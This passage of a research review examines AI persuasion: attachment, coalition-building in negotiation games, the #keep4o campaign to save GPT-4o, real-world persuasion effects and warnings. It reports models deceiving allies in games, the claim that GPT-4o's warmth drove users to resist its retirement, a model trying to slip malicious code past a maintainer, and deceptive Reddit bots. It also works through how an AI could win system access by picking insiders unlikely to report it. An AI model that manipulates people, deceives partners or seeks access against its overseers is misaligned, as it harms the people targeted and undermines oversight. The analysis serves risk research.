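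Anthropic's trial came closest to testing obedience when it measured how often analysts recommended a policy that was at odds with their own estimate. The agent's lean towards a policy raised this rate by 23 percentage points, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.110). Gressel and colleagues' week-long texting trial did not test whether people would obey when they had something to lose. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether an AI could steer people towards harmful choices. Its randomised experiment with 233 people covered purchases and personal conflicts, and found that participants were susceptible to manipulation. It did not test whether a long acquaintance makes manipulation easier.

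Records of real conversations give some idea of how often people act against their own values with a model's help. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. According to Tech Digest, the model appeared to have nudged a user into a decision against the user's values in about one in 6,000 of them. That would be around 250 conversations in the sample. The true number could be higher or lower, since a transcript seldom shows what someone would have done without the model. User ratings are not much help in finding these cases either, since The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that those affected at first rated the conversations positively.

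In an experiment on obedience, participants would have to lose something by complying. They could be randomly assigned to talk to a warm or a cold chatbot for a month, earning £20 over that time. At the end, a chatbot would recommend an investment that was clearly worse than the alternative. Half the participants would hear this from the chatbot they knew and half from an unfamiliar one. If attachment leads to obedience, participants advised by a familiar, warm chatbot should accept the bad investment most often. The researchers could also vary the size of the loss to see how much people will give up.

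Some of the chatbots would give useful financial advice during the month and others would give none, to separate attachment from reliance. An experiment with about 700 people in each group could usually detect a rise in acceptance from 10% to 15%. That sample is large but feasible, since AISI's two trials together had more than 3,500 participants.

Ethics is the harder problem. Researchers can repay any money participants lose, but they can't easily undo a month of attachment, and being betrayed by something one has grown fond of is worse than being briefly tricked by a stranger. Warning participants that the chatbot may mislead them would put them on guard and spoil the test. An ethics board would probably also exclude lonely or mentally ill people, who may be the most likely to obey the chatbot. It would keep the stakes low too, which makes the result hard to interpret, because someone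 who gives up £5 to please a chatbot might refuse to give up a house.

This gap in the evidence matters a great deal for fraud, because a romance scammer needs victims to act against their own interests. It may matter less for a misaligned adviser. If an official has two defensible options and the adviser prefers one, she can follow its advice, as the analysts did, without sacrificing anything or feeling any affection for it.

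### What continued contact adds

Attachment could matter even if it never made anyone obedient, because it keeps people in contact with the model. A companion that talks to someone every evening can try again after failing to persuade them, or wait until they have lost a job or fallen out with a friend, which a persuader with only one conversation can't do. It can also renew an effect that would otherwise wear off, as most of the opinion change in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest did within months.

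Continued contact also partly makes up for models' weakness at asking questions, because users may volunteer within weeks what a model rarely asks about. Participants in the four-week trial said they were comfortable sharing personal information with every version of the chatbot, warm or cold, and rated their comfort at 68 out of 100 on average. Those who discussed personal matters became more comfortable over the month than those who discussed policy.

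Repeated contact may also lead people to seek more of it. A month with a warm chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. But participants only reported their intentions, and they had agreed to turn up every weekday. The warm versions also became less appealing over time, which suggests that many people would stop using them outside a study.

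Reliance may keep people using an agent more than affection does, since an analyst who gets bored with a useful agent still needs it to finish a report. Reliance is also already common. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks.

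However, each additional week of contact also gives the person another chance to catch a manipulator's lie, compare notes with a colleague or notice that the advice always favors the same outcome. The analysts had about an hour with one agent, and none of them suspected that its preferences had been set in advance.

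## Can models form and hold together coalitions?

Current models can make deals with several rivals in a board game, and the best of them win about as often as people do. There is much less evidence that a model can recruit several people to one cause or keep them together. The best-known case of people rallying around a model is the campaign to save OpenAI's GPT-4o, and nothing suggests that the model planned it.

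### What a group adds to the task

The shipping company's assistant had nearly won Dana over when Omar from security joined the thread. It now needs both of them, but Dana wants to avoid blame, while Omar wants a named person to answer for the machine's access. The assistant could privately promise Dana that nobody will hold her responsible, and privately tell Omar that Dana has agreed to be the responsible person. Each message might persuade its reader, but the plan would fail as soon as Dana and Omar compared messages.

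Unlike a persuader with one listener, a coalition-builder has to keep its accounts consistent across private talks. It also has to choose whom to approach and in what order. If the assistant had gone to Omar first, he might have written a rule for such requests, and Dana could have pointed to that rule if anything went wrong. The builder also has to offer each person something different, make its promises believable, and hold the group together when somebody's interests change.

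A simple game shows why the last of these is so hard. Ana, Ben and Cleo compete for a prize of 120 points. Any two can win it by joining forces and split it however they like, while the third gets nothing. Ana and Ben agree to take 60 each. Cleo would get nothing from that deal, so she offers Ben more than 60 to join her instead, and the players begin bidding for partners.

| Latest deal | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
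|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben split the prize evenly | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Cleo offers Ben more | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| Ana offers Cleo more | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Ben offers Ana more | 65 | 55 | 0 |

Each new deal leaves both of its members better off than they were under the previous one, so the bidding never has to stop. A split would be safe only if every pair already had at least the 120 points it could win by itself. If the shares are a, b and c, that means

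a + b ≥ 120, b + c ≥ 120 and a + c ≥ 120

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 360, so the shares would have to total at least 180 points, but there are only 120. Whatever split the three agree on, two of them can do better by breaking the agreement.

Sharing the prize three ways doesn't help. At 40 points each, nobody gains by leaving alone, but any two can leave together and take 60 each. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the same distinction in a mathematical treatment of AI agents that sort themselves into groups. It gives conditions under which the agents will probably reach a grouping where no single agent gains by leaving, though a subgroup still may. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies a similar problem and assumes that each agent belongs to exactly one group at a time. Neither model includes people, who often belong to several groups with conflicting demands.

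Real groups often hold together anyway, because people keep promises, dislike some of the alternatives or care about more than the prize. Suppose Ben and Cleo have quarrelled and refuse to work together. Ana is then the only partner available to either of them, so she can offer 20 points to whoever accepts first and keep 100. But she has to know about the quarrel, and they might not tell her.

A player who is trusted less also has to promise more to win a partner. Suppose the organiser gives the whole prize to whoever proposed the winning deal, and that player is supposed to pass on the partner's share. Ana promises Ben 80 points, but he thinks there is only a 60% chance that she will hand them over. Cleo promises him 55, and he is 90% sure of her. Ana's offer is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 points to him and Cleo's is worth 0.9 × 55 = 49.5, so he sides with Cleo even though she promises 25 points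 less. Ana might promise 60 points to both Ben and Cleo to make sure that one of them joins her. If they tell each other about her offers, they can split the prize without her.

### Cicero and the trouble with Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so alliances depend on promises that nothing enforces. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a system that combined a language model with strategic planning and played the game at a human level. Its performance looked like evidence that a machine could manage allies.

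*More victories, less cooperation* (Wongkamjan and others, 2024) analysed Cicero's play. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the point that planning ability matters more in Diplomacy than how players coordinate. A player who understands the board better than everyone else can win without being an especially good ally, so Cicero's results, which are also old, are weak evidence about coalition-building.

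### A game built around deals

O'Neill and colleagues designed a simplified version of Risk to make planning easier and alliances more important. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions, and sees only the territories it holds or borders. The first to reach its goal wins alone.

Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. They might share information, agree not to attack each other, or promise support, which means placing troops on the other player's territory. Deals are not binding, and players may lie.

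In one of the games, a model called Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, and allied itself with both Blue and Green. It then talked Blue into attacking Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, rebuilt the alliance and used Blue's support until it could turn on Blue and win.

The researchers recruited 40 students and academics at their university, who played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. They then ran games with only AI players, from the same starting positions. The AI players were six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Some were small, and the strongest was Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026.

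| Per game or deal | Humans | Average of the six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Opponents negotiated with | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

Humans bargained harder than the models and gave away much less. They were also less reliable partners, although the difference is clear only when they are compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap in reliability between humans and the average model was about five percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The difference between humans and models in how often they accepted a first offer narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

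Agreeableness does not necessarily stop models from managing allies well. O'Neill and colleagues mention a likely cause of this agreeableness, the conflict between being a helpful assistant, which companies train models to be, and being a competitor. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted first offers most often and promised the most troops, yet it won as often as the humans did. Its internal reasoning also showed that it had sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the average model. A player loses little by accepting a deal it plans to break, but Gemini kept most of its agreements. It may also have won because it played the board better.

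A more direct test is to change how models negotiate and see whether they win more. Without special instructions, the average model won 22.2% of games from a larger set of 162 starting positions. When the researchers barred it from negotiating, it won 12.3%, so the deals mattered. When they told it to stick to one partner, it kept more of its agreements (77% compared with about 71%) but won 16.7% of games, though the drop from 22.2% could be chance.

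The other instructions were based on what the humans had done. Telling the model to demand better terms and telling it to seek more support from opponents each raised its win rate to 30.9%. Telling it to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7%. Under that instruction, it sent deceptive messages in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%, and kept fewer of its agreements.

The rise from 22.2% to 32.7% amounts to 17 extra wins in 162 games. The three instructions did about equally well, so this is poor evidence that lying works better than hard bargaining. Still, a few lines of text removed much of what was holding the models back. As in MindGames, the weakness seems to come mostly from the models' default behavior.

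It is unclear how much the instructions would help against people, because the researchers tested them only against other models, which close deals in 94% of their negotiations and usually accept the first offer. Lying works well against such partners. People made more counteroffers and walked away more often, so the deceptive model might have done worse against them. In an office, people would also remember the lie the following week.

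The game also rewards forming alliances much more than keeping them. Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end in betrayal or become irrelevant. Players talk only in pairs, so two allies can't read the same message in a group channel, as Dana and Omar can. No game had more than one human, so no model had to win over two people at once.

### Promises that nothing enforces

An ally who expects betrayal at the end has a reason to leave early. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested how models behave when betrayal carries no penalty. Pairs of players chose whether to cooperate in each of ten rounds. If both cooperated, they got 3 points each, and if neither did, they got 1 each. If only one cooperated, the defector got 5 points and the other got none. Everyone knew which round was the last, so a player could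 defect in it without facing retaliation.

Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, while people in comparable experiments usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in the last round either, yet in *Cooperate to Compete* it kept more of its agreements than the humans did. The games differ in many ways, but one explanation that fits both results is that the model keeps agreements while a partner can still punish it for breaking them.

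That would be enough for a short alliance. It would matter much more in threat models where an AI needs human allies only until machines can replace them, because a clever ally would ask what the AI would do once it could replace them, and could learn little about that from the AI's good behaviour up to then.

Past behaviour may also be a poor guide because companies keep replacing the models. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, both among OpenAI's smallest models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Someone who has learned over months to rely on one version may find that the next keeps its promises far less often, even if the product's name hasn't changed.

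### Several people at once

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to test whether a model can win over several people at the same time. The large persuasion experiments, such as those by Hackenburg and colleagues, pair one persuader with one listener. Group experiments are harder to run because everyone has to be online together, and one person leaving can spoil the session. They also need more people, since a group of five that reaches one decision yields one result instead of five.

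*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one of the experiments closest to a test of coalition-building. GPT-4.1, now an old model, played a persuader and, in some conditions, also a second listener alongside the human participant. People tended to come around to the persuader's view when they saw the other listener do so. Each conversation had only one human to persuade, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can reconcile two people who want different things.

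It does suggest, though, that a model able to run several accounts could take a shortcut by supplying a group's first members itself. They are often the hardest to get, because nobody wants to be the only one. This should work best among strangers online, where nobody can tell who is real. It wouldn't work with Dana and Omar, who know everyone who has a say over the database.

### Allies nobody recruited

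OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested immediately, and within about a day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for paying users. "ok, we hear you all on 4o", he wrote, in a reply that the blogger Willison recorded. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 and did not reverse that decision.

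For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. About 11% of the posts with interpretable content were mainly about collective action, such as spreading petitions. In their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners called themselves "a global coalition of AI users and developers."

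One motive was attachment of the kind that four weeks of daily conversation can produce. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. But 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% said no other model was an adequate replacement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests the campaign was grief over a replaced model rather than a judgement about lost abilities. Going by Wu's figures, it seems to have been both, as well as an argument about consumer rights.

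*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first protest more closely, using 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no mention of lost choice. The first group had only 31 posts, so the 52% figure is rough. The difference fits Lai's view that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. If that is right, much of the coordination came from OpenAI taking the model away from everybody on the same day.

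Whether this counts as coalition-building depends on whether the term means a result or a skill. The campaigners were plainly a coalition, and GPT-4o had given them different things, such as companionship for one user and business help for another. But it did so in separate conversations, because they asked, and there was no sign that it was trying to gather supporters.

It also avoided most of the difficulties Ana faced. One user's access to GPT-4o took nothing from another's, so users had no prize to split and no reason to outbid each other. The model also had no promises to keep. Even if it had told a thousand users that each was its favourite, they could all still have signed the same petition.

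Some researchers nevertheless see the campaign as a kind of self-preservation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* sets out the argument. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on people's feedback, which favoured warm and attentive replies. Those replies made users loyal, and they defended the model. The argument does not require the model to want anything. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon argued that the campaign was evidence that GPT-4o was unsafe, because the model had influenced people to resist its retirement.

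Roon had also noticed that many of the private messages asking for the model's return were "clearly written by 4o", according to a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). This is eerie, but people who use a chatbot for all their writing will naturally use it to write a complaint. It would be more worrying if GPT-4o had suggested sending the messages, but their text doesn't show whose idea they were.

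Some users report behaviour closer to recruitment. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post from September 2025, describes chatbot personas that persuade their users to promote certain interests, including the creation of more such personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* adds that these users often become advocates for AI rights, especially for a form of memory and continuity. In these accounts the chatbot's words push people towards a cause, but this doesn't establish that it has a plan, because the same kind of conversation can recur with many users without anything coordinating them. A chatbot with a plan would change its approach when one failed, or target people whose support it lacked. Showing this would require records of many conversations over time.

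Whether a model intended to win supporters matters less to a company that wants to switch it off. In August 2025, support that the model had not planned reversed such a decision in about a day. No model has achieved as much in a laboratory. A model that did want allies could start with the people who already liked it.

But some of the support was shallow, and its influence did not last. OpenAI (2026) justified the final retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners objected that free users couldn't choose it and that the system kept switching others to newer models. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the main petition had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. A later petition for OpenAI to release the model for research had 472. A little over thirty people came to the campaigners' vigil outside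 the company's offices in February.

OpenAI had also made the supporters a rival offer. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and tone. This is roughly what Cleo did to Ana by offering Ben a better deal. A coalition-builder would have responded with a new offer to wavering supporters, but GPT-4o could not change what it offered. The remaining campaigners lowered their demands. They had first asked for the model back, and by July 2026 some were asking OpenAI to promise at least not to delete it.

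## Do effects measured in studies appear in the world?

The effects measured in studies have mostly not appeared so far in elections or on social media, where most people ignore what a chatbot sends them. Study participants have already agreed to talk, whereas a political campaign must first get people to do so. A system that already works alongside its targets doesn't have this problem, so the poor results of mass campaigns are less reassuring about threats that require influencing only a few people.

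### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the closest thing yet to a test of everyday exposure. Kalla also worked on the survey experiments in which Chen and colleagues found models more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In the new study, 3,160 people had a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

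Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

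The stealth effect could be small because the chatbot rarely got a chance to argue or because its arguments did little when it did. If only one participant in ten raised the policy, and each of them moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. The average would be the same if everyone raised the policy and moved a tenth as far. Both cases would be equally disappointing to a campaign that only cares about the total effect, but in the first case the chatbot would be very persuasive to people who raised the policy.

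A chatbot that tries to persuade people covertly also can't use the method that seems to work best, which is to make many factual claims. If it did this to someone who wanted help with a household budget, they would notice that it was trying to persuade them.

The experiment is close to the scenario that worries Burtell and Woodside, in which a companion chatbot works on a voter's doubts every evening. Their chatbot could bring up the election itself, while the one in the experiment had to wait for the topic to come up. An AI adviser to an official wouldn't have to wait long either, because the official would often be asking about the same decision the adviser is trying to influence. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had to discuss their four choices with the agent, and it influenced them a great deal.

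### What is left after ten months

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the contest between models and expert persuaders to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. The conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten.

| Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect five to ten months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
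|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over the humans shrank to 1.5 percentage points. About four and a half months after their conversation, participants in the donation experiment could donate again, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

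An earlier follow-up suggests that the loss is fastest at first. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect lost 60% of its strength every month, about 1% would remain after five months and almost none after ten, much less than the 14% in the later study. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but a small part of the change does seem to last.

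People often doubt such experiments because participants may just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. The part of the effect that lasted is also evidence against this, since people have little reason to keep that up for most of a year. However, an effect of 1.9 points is small for a threat model in which millions of people have to support an AI for years. The AI would have to keep renewing the effect, which is easier with people who depend on the AI and come back to it every day.

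### The midterms and the fake accounts

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. With $100,000, a campaign could therefore persuade about 1,300 to 2,100 voters instead of 1,000. That gain would be useful to a campaign, but it is modest for a technology that makes producing the messages almost free. Most of the remaining cost presumably goes to getting people to listen.

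Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and finds no sign of large effects outside studies. If every campaign and intelligence agency can now use a persuader that beats champion debaters, the results should be visible somewhere, most obviously in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it. If the ads had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

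This evidence is weaker than it looks. Polls miss for many reasons, and they would already reflect any persuasion that happened before the last poll. Like any advertisement, an AI-generated one can't answer a viewer's objection, so its failure is very little evidence of what a model can do in conversation.

The record of foreign influence operations has a similar limit. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation's material spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, which is a good illustration of the attention problem. But OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024, so the early cases involved old models. It can also report only the operations it has caught, so the record would omit any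 that fooled both their readers and OpenAI.

Tadepalli also doubts that anyone has ever changed their mind because of a post by an anonymous bot account. The doubt is reasonable, but people don't reliably report what influenced them. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning where they had got them.

Text messages from some campaigns are a better test, because the voter could reply and the model could answer. In one such campaign, which Tadepalli cites from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, only 1.7% of the voters contacted responded, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the exchange for an hour or more. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives higher figures from another firm, which counts people who exchange ten or more texts. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a group called Defend Our Courts used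 an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in Wisconsin and got a little over 10,000 replies.

| Campaign or firm | Share who reply | Share of those who stay | Replies per 100,000 people | People who stay per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 10–20% | 1,700 | 170–340 |
| Firm in NPR's report | 5–10% | 10–20% | 5,000–10,000 | 500–2,000 |
| Defend Our Courts | about 0.9% | – | about 900 | – |

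All three figures come from the senders, and people who sell or pay for a service like this have some reason to make it look effective. The highest estimate of replies is about ten times the lowest, but even by that estimate, at most 2,000 of every 100,000 people have a real conversation.

If everyone who stayed in the first campaign changed their mind as often as people did after Kalla's open conversation, an effect of 21 percentage points on 170 to 340 people would mean 36 to 71 changed minds per 100,000 voters contacted. That could decide a very close race, but it isn't mass persuasion. The real number is probably lower, because the people who answer a campaign's texts are not a random sample, and many of them may already support the candidate. CBS News also describes campaigns that used AI texting mainly to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

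### Fifty insiders

Suppose an AI wants access to a system, and only 50 people at the company could grant it. At the midterm campaign's rates, on average 0.85 people would reply and between 0.09 and 0.17 would stay for a long conversation. That gives an 8 to 16% chance that even one insider would stay, and that person would still have to agree to grant access. If an outsider has to approach insiders by unsolicited text, the attention problem protects a small group even better than a large one.

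But an AI that works at the company is harder to ignore than an unsolicited text. Dana could ignore the shipping company's assistant for two days, but not forever, because its request was in her queue. Nearly everyone replies to an assistant like this and stays in the conversation, so its influence depends on how many would agree.

That number can be very small and still be dangerous. Suppose each of the 50 has a 1% chance of granting a request they ought to refuse. (The figure is invented, though it is the same size as Kalla's stealth effect on a yes-or-no question.) An experiment on these people would report an average effect of one percentage point, and most readers would call that negligible. Yet the chance that at least one of the 50 agrees is

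1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. This is why averages over thousands of voters say little about threats that need one or two people. A politician needs the average to move, while an intruder needs one exception.

The argument has two weak points. First, it works only if the AI can succeed with any one of the 50. If it needs both Dana and Omar, and each has an independent 1% chance of agreeing, its chance of success is one in 10,000. Second, a voter who deletes a text does the campaign no harm, but an employee who refuses a strange request may report it to security. If one in ten of those who refuse do so, and the AI approaches people one at a time until somebody agrees or reports it, its chance of getting someone to agree falls from 39% to about 9%.

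An AI could recover most of the difference if it knew which colleagues would report it and left them alone. About 45 people would remain, and the chance that at least one agrees would be 36%. So the ability to read people, which adds little in a 15-minute policy debate, could matter a great deal when there are only a few targets and a mistake has serious consequences. o3 lacked this kind of ability in MindGames when the target volunteered nothing.

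Nobody has run an experiment like this on real employees with real access. The 1% could be far too high, since handing over access is a much bigger step than changing an answer about economic policy. It could also be too low if the employee is tired and the assistant has been right all year.

### When people start the conversation

Whoever runs a popular chatbot also has less trouble getting people's attention, because people come to it. In a Pew Research Center survey reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), about half of American adults said they used chatbots. About 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, said they searched for information with them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop one candidate for mayor and asked Claude how to vote. Claude linked to voter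 guides, described each race and recommended the incumbent.

She might have voted for the incumbent anyway. But she brought up the subject and asked for a recommendation, so her case is closer to Kalla's open conversation than to the stealth one. If a company or a misaligned model slanted such answers, we couldn't use the midterm texting figures to estimate how many people it would reach, because people like her seek out the answers themselves. Most research so far offers little evidence about who would choose to listen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that it mostly measures attitude change in people who have no choice about being exposed, and leaves aside whether they find such outreach legitimate.

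The best-known covert test outside a laboratory also took place where people were asking for arguments. Researchers from Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts used GPT-4o, now an old model, and Linch reports that they ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in a similar task, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile.

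The accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers rightly dropped the study after a backlash, since nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Linch still considers it more realistic than most experiments, because anyone who uses AI for takeover or fraud will be just as unscrupulous. An ethics board would never allow such lies in a laboratory test, so ordinary studies may underestimate what such a persuader can do.

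It is unclear how much the lies helped. The contractors judged written arguments, while the forum's users decided whether their own minds had changed, so the gap between the 78th and the 98th percentile may come partly from how each test was scored. A false life story can probably gain trust that would otherwise take many turns to earn. But the forum's members had come to hear the other side, unlike most people on the internet. The experiment therefore supports both camps, since it shows that a model can be very persuasive in the real world with people who want to listen, but not how to find such people elsewhere.

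Other cases have come to light without an experiment. AISI lists reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, and of extremist groups that used it to recruit more people. The audience can be small, since a fake IT worker may have to convince only a few people at one employer. In the summer of 2026, a model AISI was testing on a cyber security challenge tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI notes such examples show that the risk exists but not how often the attempts succeed.

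### An overall estimate

In October 2026 the research organisation Forethought published an attempt by Linch to weigh the experiments against the lack of visible effects. Linch rates persuasive ability on a four-level scale: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and superhuman persuasion. Examples of the third level include Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk. Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the first two levels.

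That is far below what the results against debaters and canvassers suggest, partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include holding attention, inventing ideologies and shaping what a whole society takes for granted. A model can beat a canvasser in a 14-minute text conversation and still be mediocre at most of these. Linch also gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, but allows that both may understate what the latest models could do if used as effectively as possible.

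The estimate seems reasonable as a measure of AI's current influence, but it probably understates the models' skill, because effects in the world can be small for other reasons. Campaigns may have used the models clumsily or spent their money on advertisements, and most voters never read the texts. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves note that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more in mass persuasion. If limited exposure is the main obstacle, AI's influence could grow quickly without any improvement in the models, as more people use them for work and email.

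### Do warnings help?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI barely changes how much it persuades them, but telling them that it has been instructed to change their minds cuts the effect by about half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both notices in late July 2026, days before the European Union began to require chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. 1,500 UK adults discussed one of 60 policies with the same persuasive chatbot, which they knew was acting for a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

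| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed even though nearly everyone remembered it. In every group, 98 or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. The result is also compatible with Tomaino's finding that people argue less when they believe their partner is a machine, because all three groups believed this.

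People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice. In real life, though, many would presumably never have started the conversation, in which case the study understates how much the notice protects people.

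A general warning about AI persuasion may work without revealing the AI's instructions, which a misaligned AI or a fraudster will not disclose. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave Americans a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 59%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. A company could therefore warn its staff about an AI without knowing whether the AI has a hidden goal, or what that goal is.

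Warnings could do harm if they make people distrust AI in general, including when it is right. Orchinik and Rand found that general trust fell by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 100, which was not a significant drop. But they did not test whether warned people also resist accurate and useful advice from an AI, such as arguments against a conspiracy theory they believe.

Shopping is a less encouraging case. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot secretly promoted sponsored books without any restrictions, 61.2% of participants chose one. Another group saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. The chatbot still sold many more sponsored books than simple product placement did. Perhaps the warned shoppers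 recognized the promotion but didn't mind it, because they saw little difference between one novel and another. People may be similarly indifferent to a colleague's choice between two defensible methods, which would help explain why warnings failed in the research Requarth cites.

The participants in these experiments had not already seen the warning many times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of a disclosure may weaken as people get used to it, and a notice at the top of every thread with an AI assistant would soon be as familiar as cookie notices are. Even if a warning kept halving the effect, considerable risk would remain when only one of many people needs to agree. If each of the 50 insiders had a 0.5% chance of agreeing instead of 1%, the chance that at least one agrees would fall from 39% to 22%.

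## Does a model that can manipulate do so, and how is this tested?

Models often use manipulative tactics when told to, and sometimes when given only a goal. How often they do so varies so much by task that no single score can describe a model's tendency to manipulate. This matters for risk estimates such as the one about the 50 insiders, which assumed that the AI would try to win over each of them.

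Researchers can test efficacy by checking whether people changed their minds. Propensity is harder to test, because a model that manipulates nobody during a test may have had no reason to. Researchers therefore have to give the model a reason, and the results depend a lot on which one they choose.

### A hidden goal and a set of cards

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, on the topics of public policy, personal finance and health.

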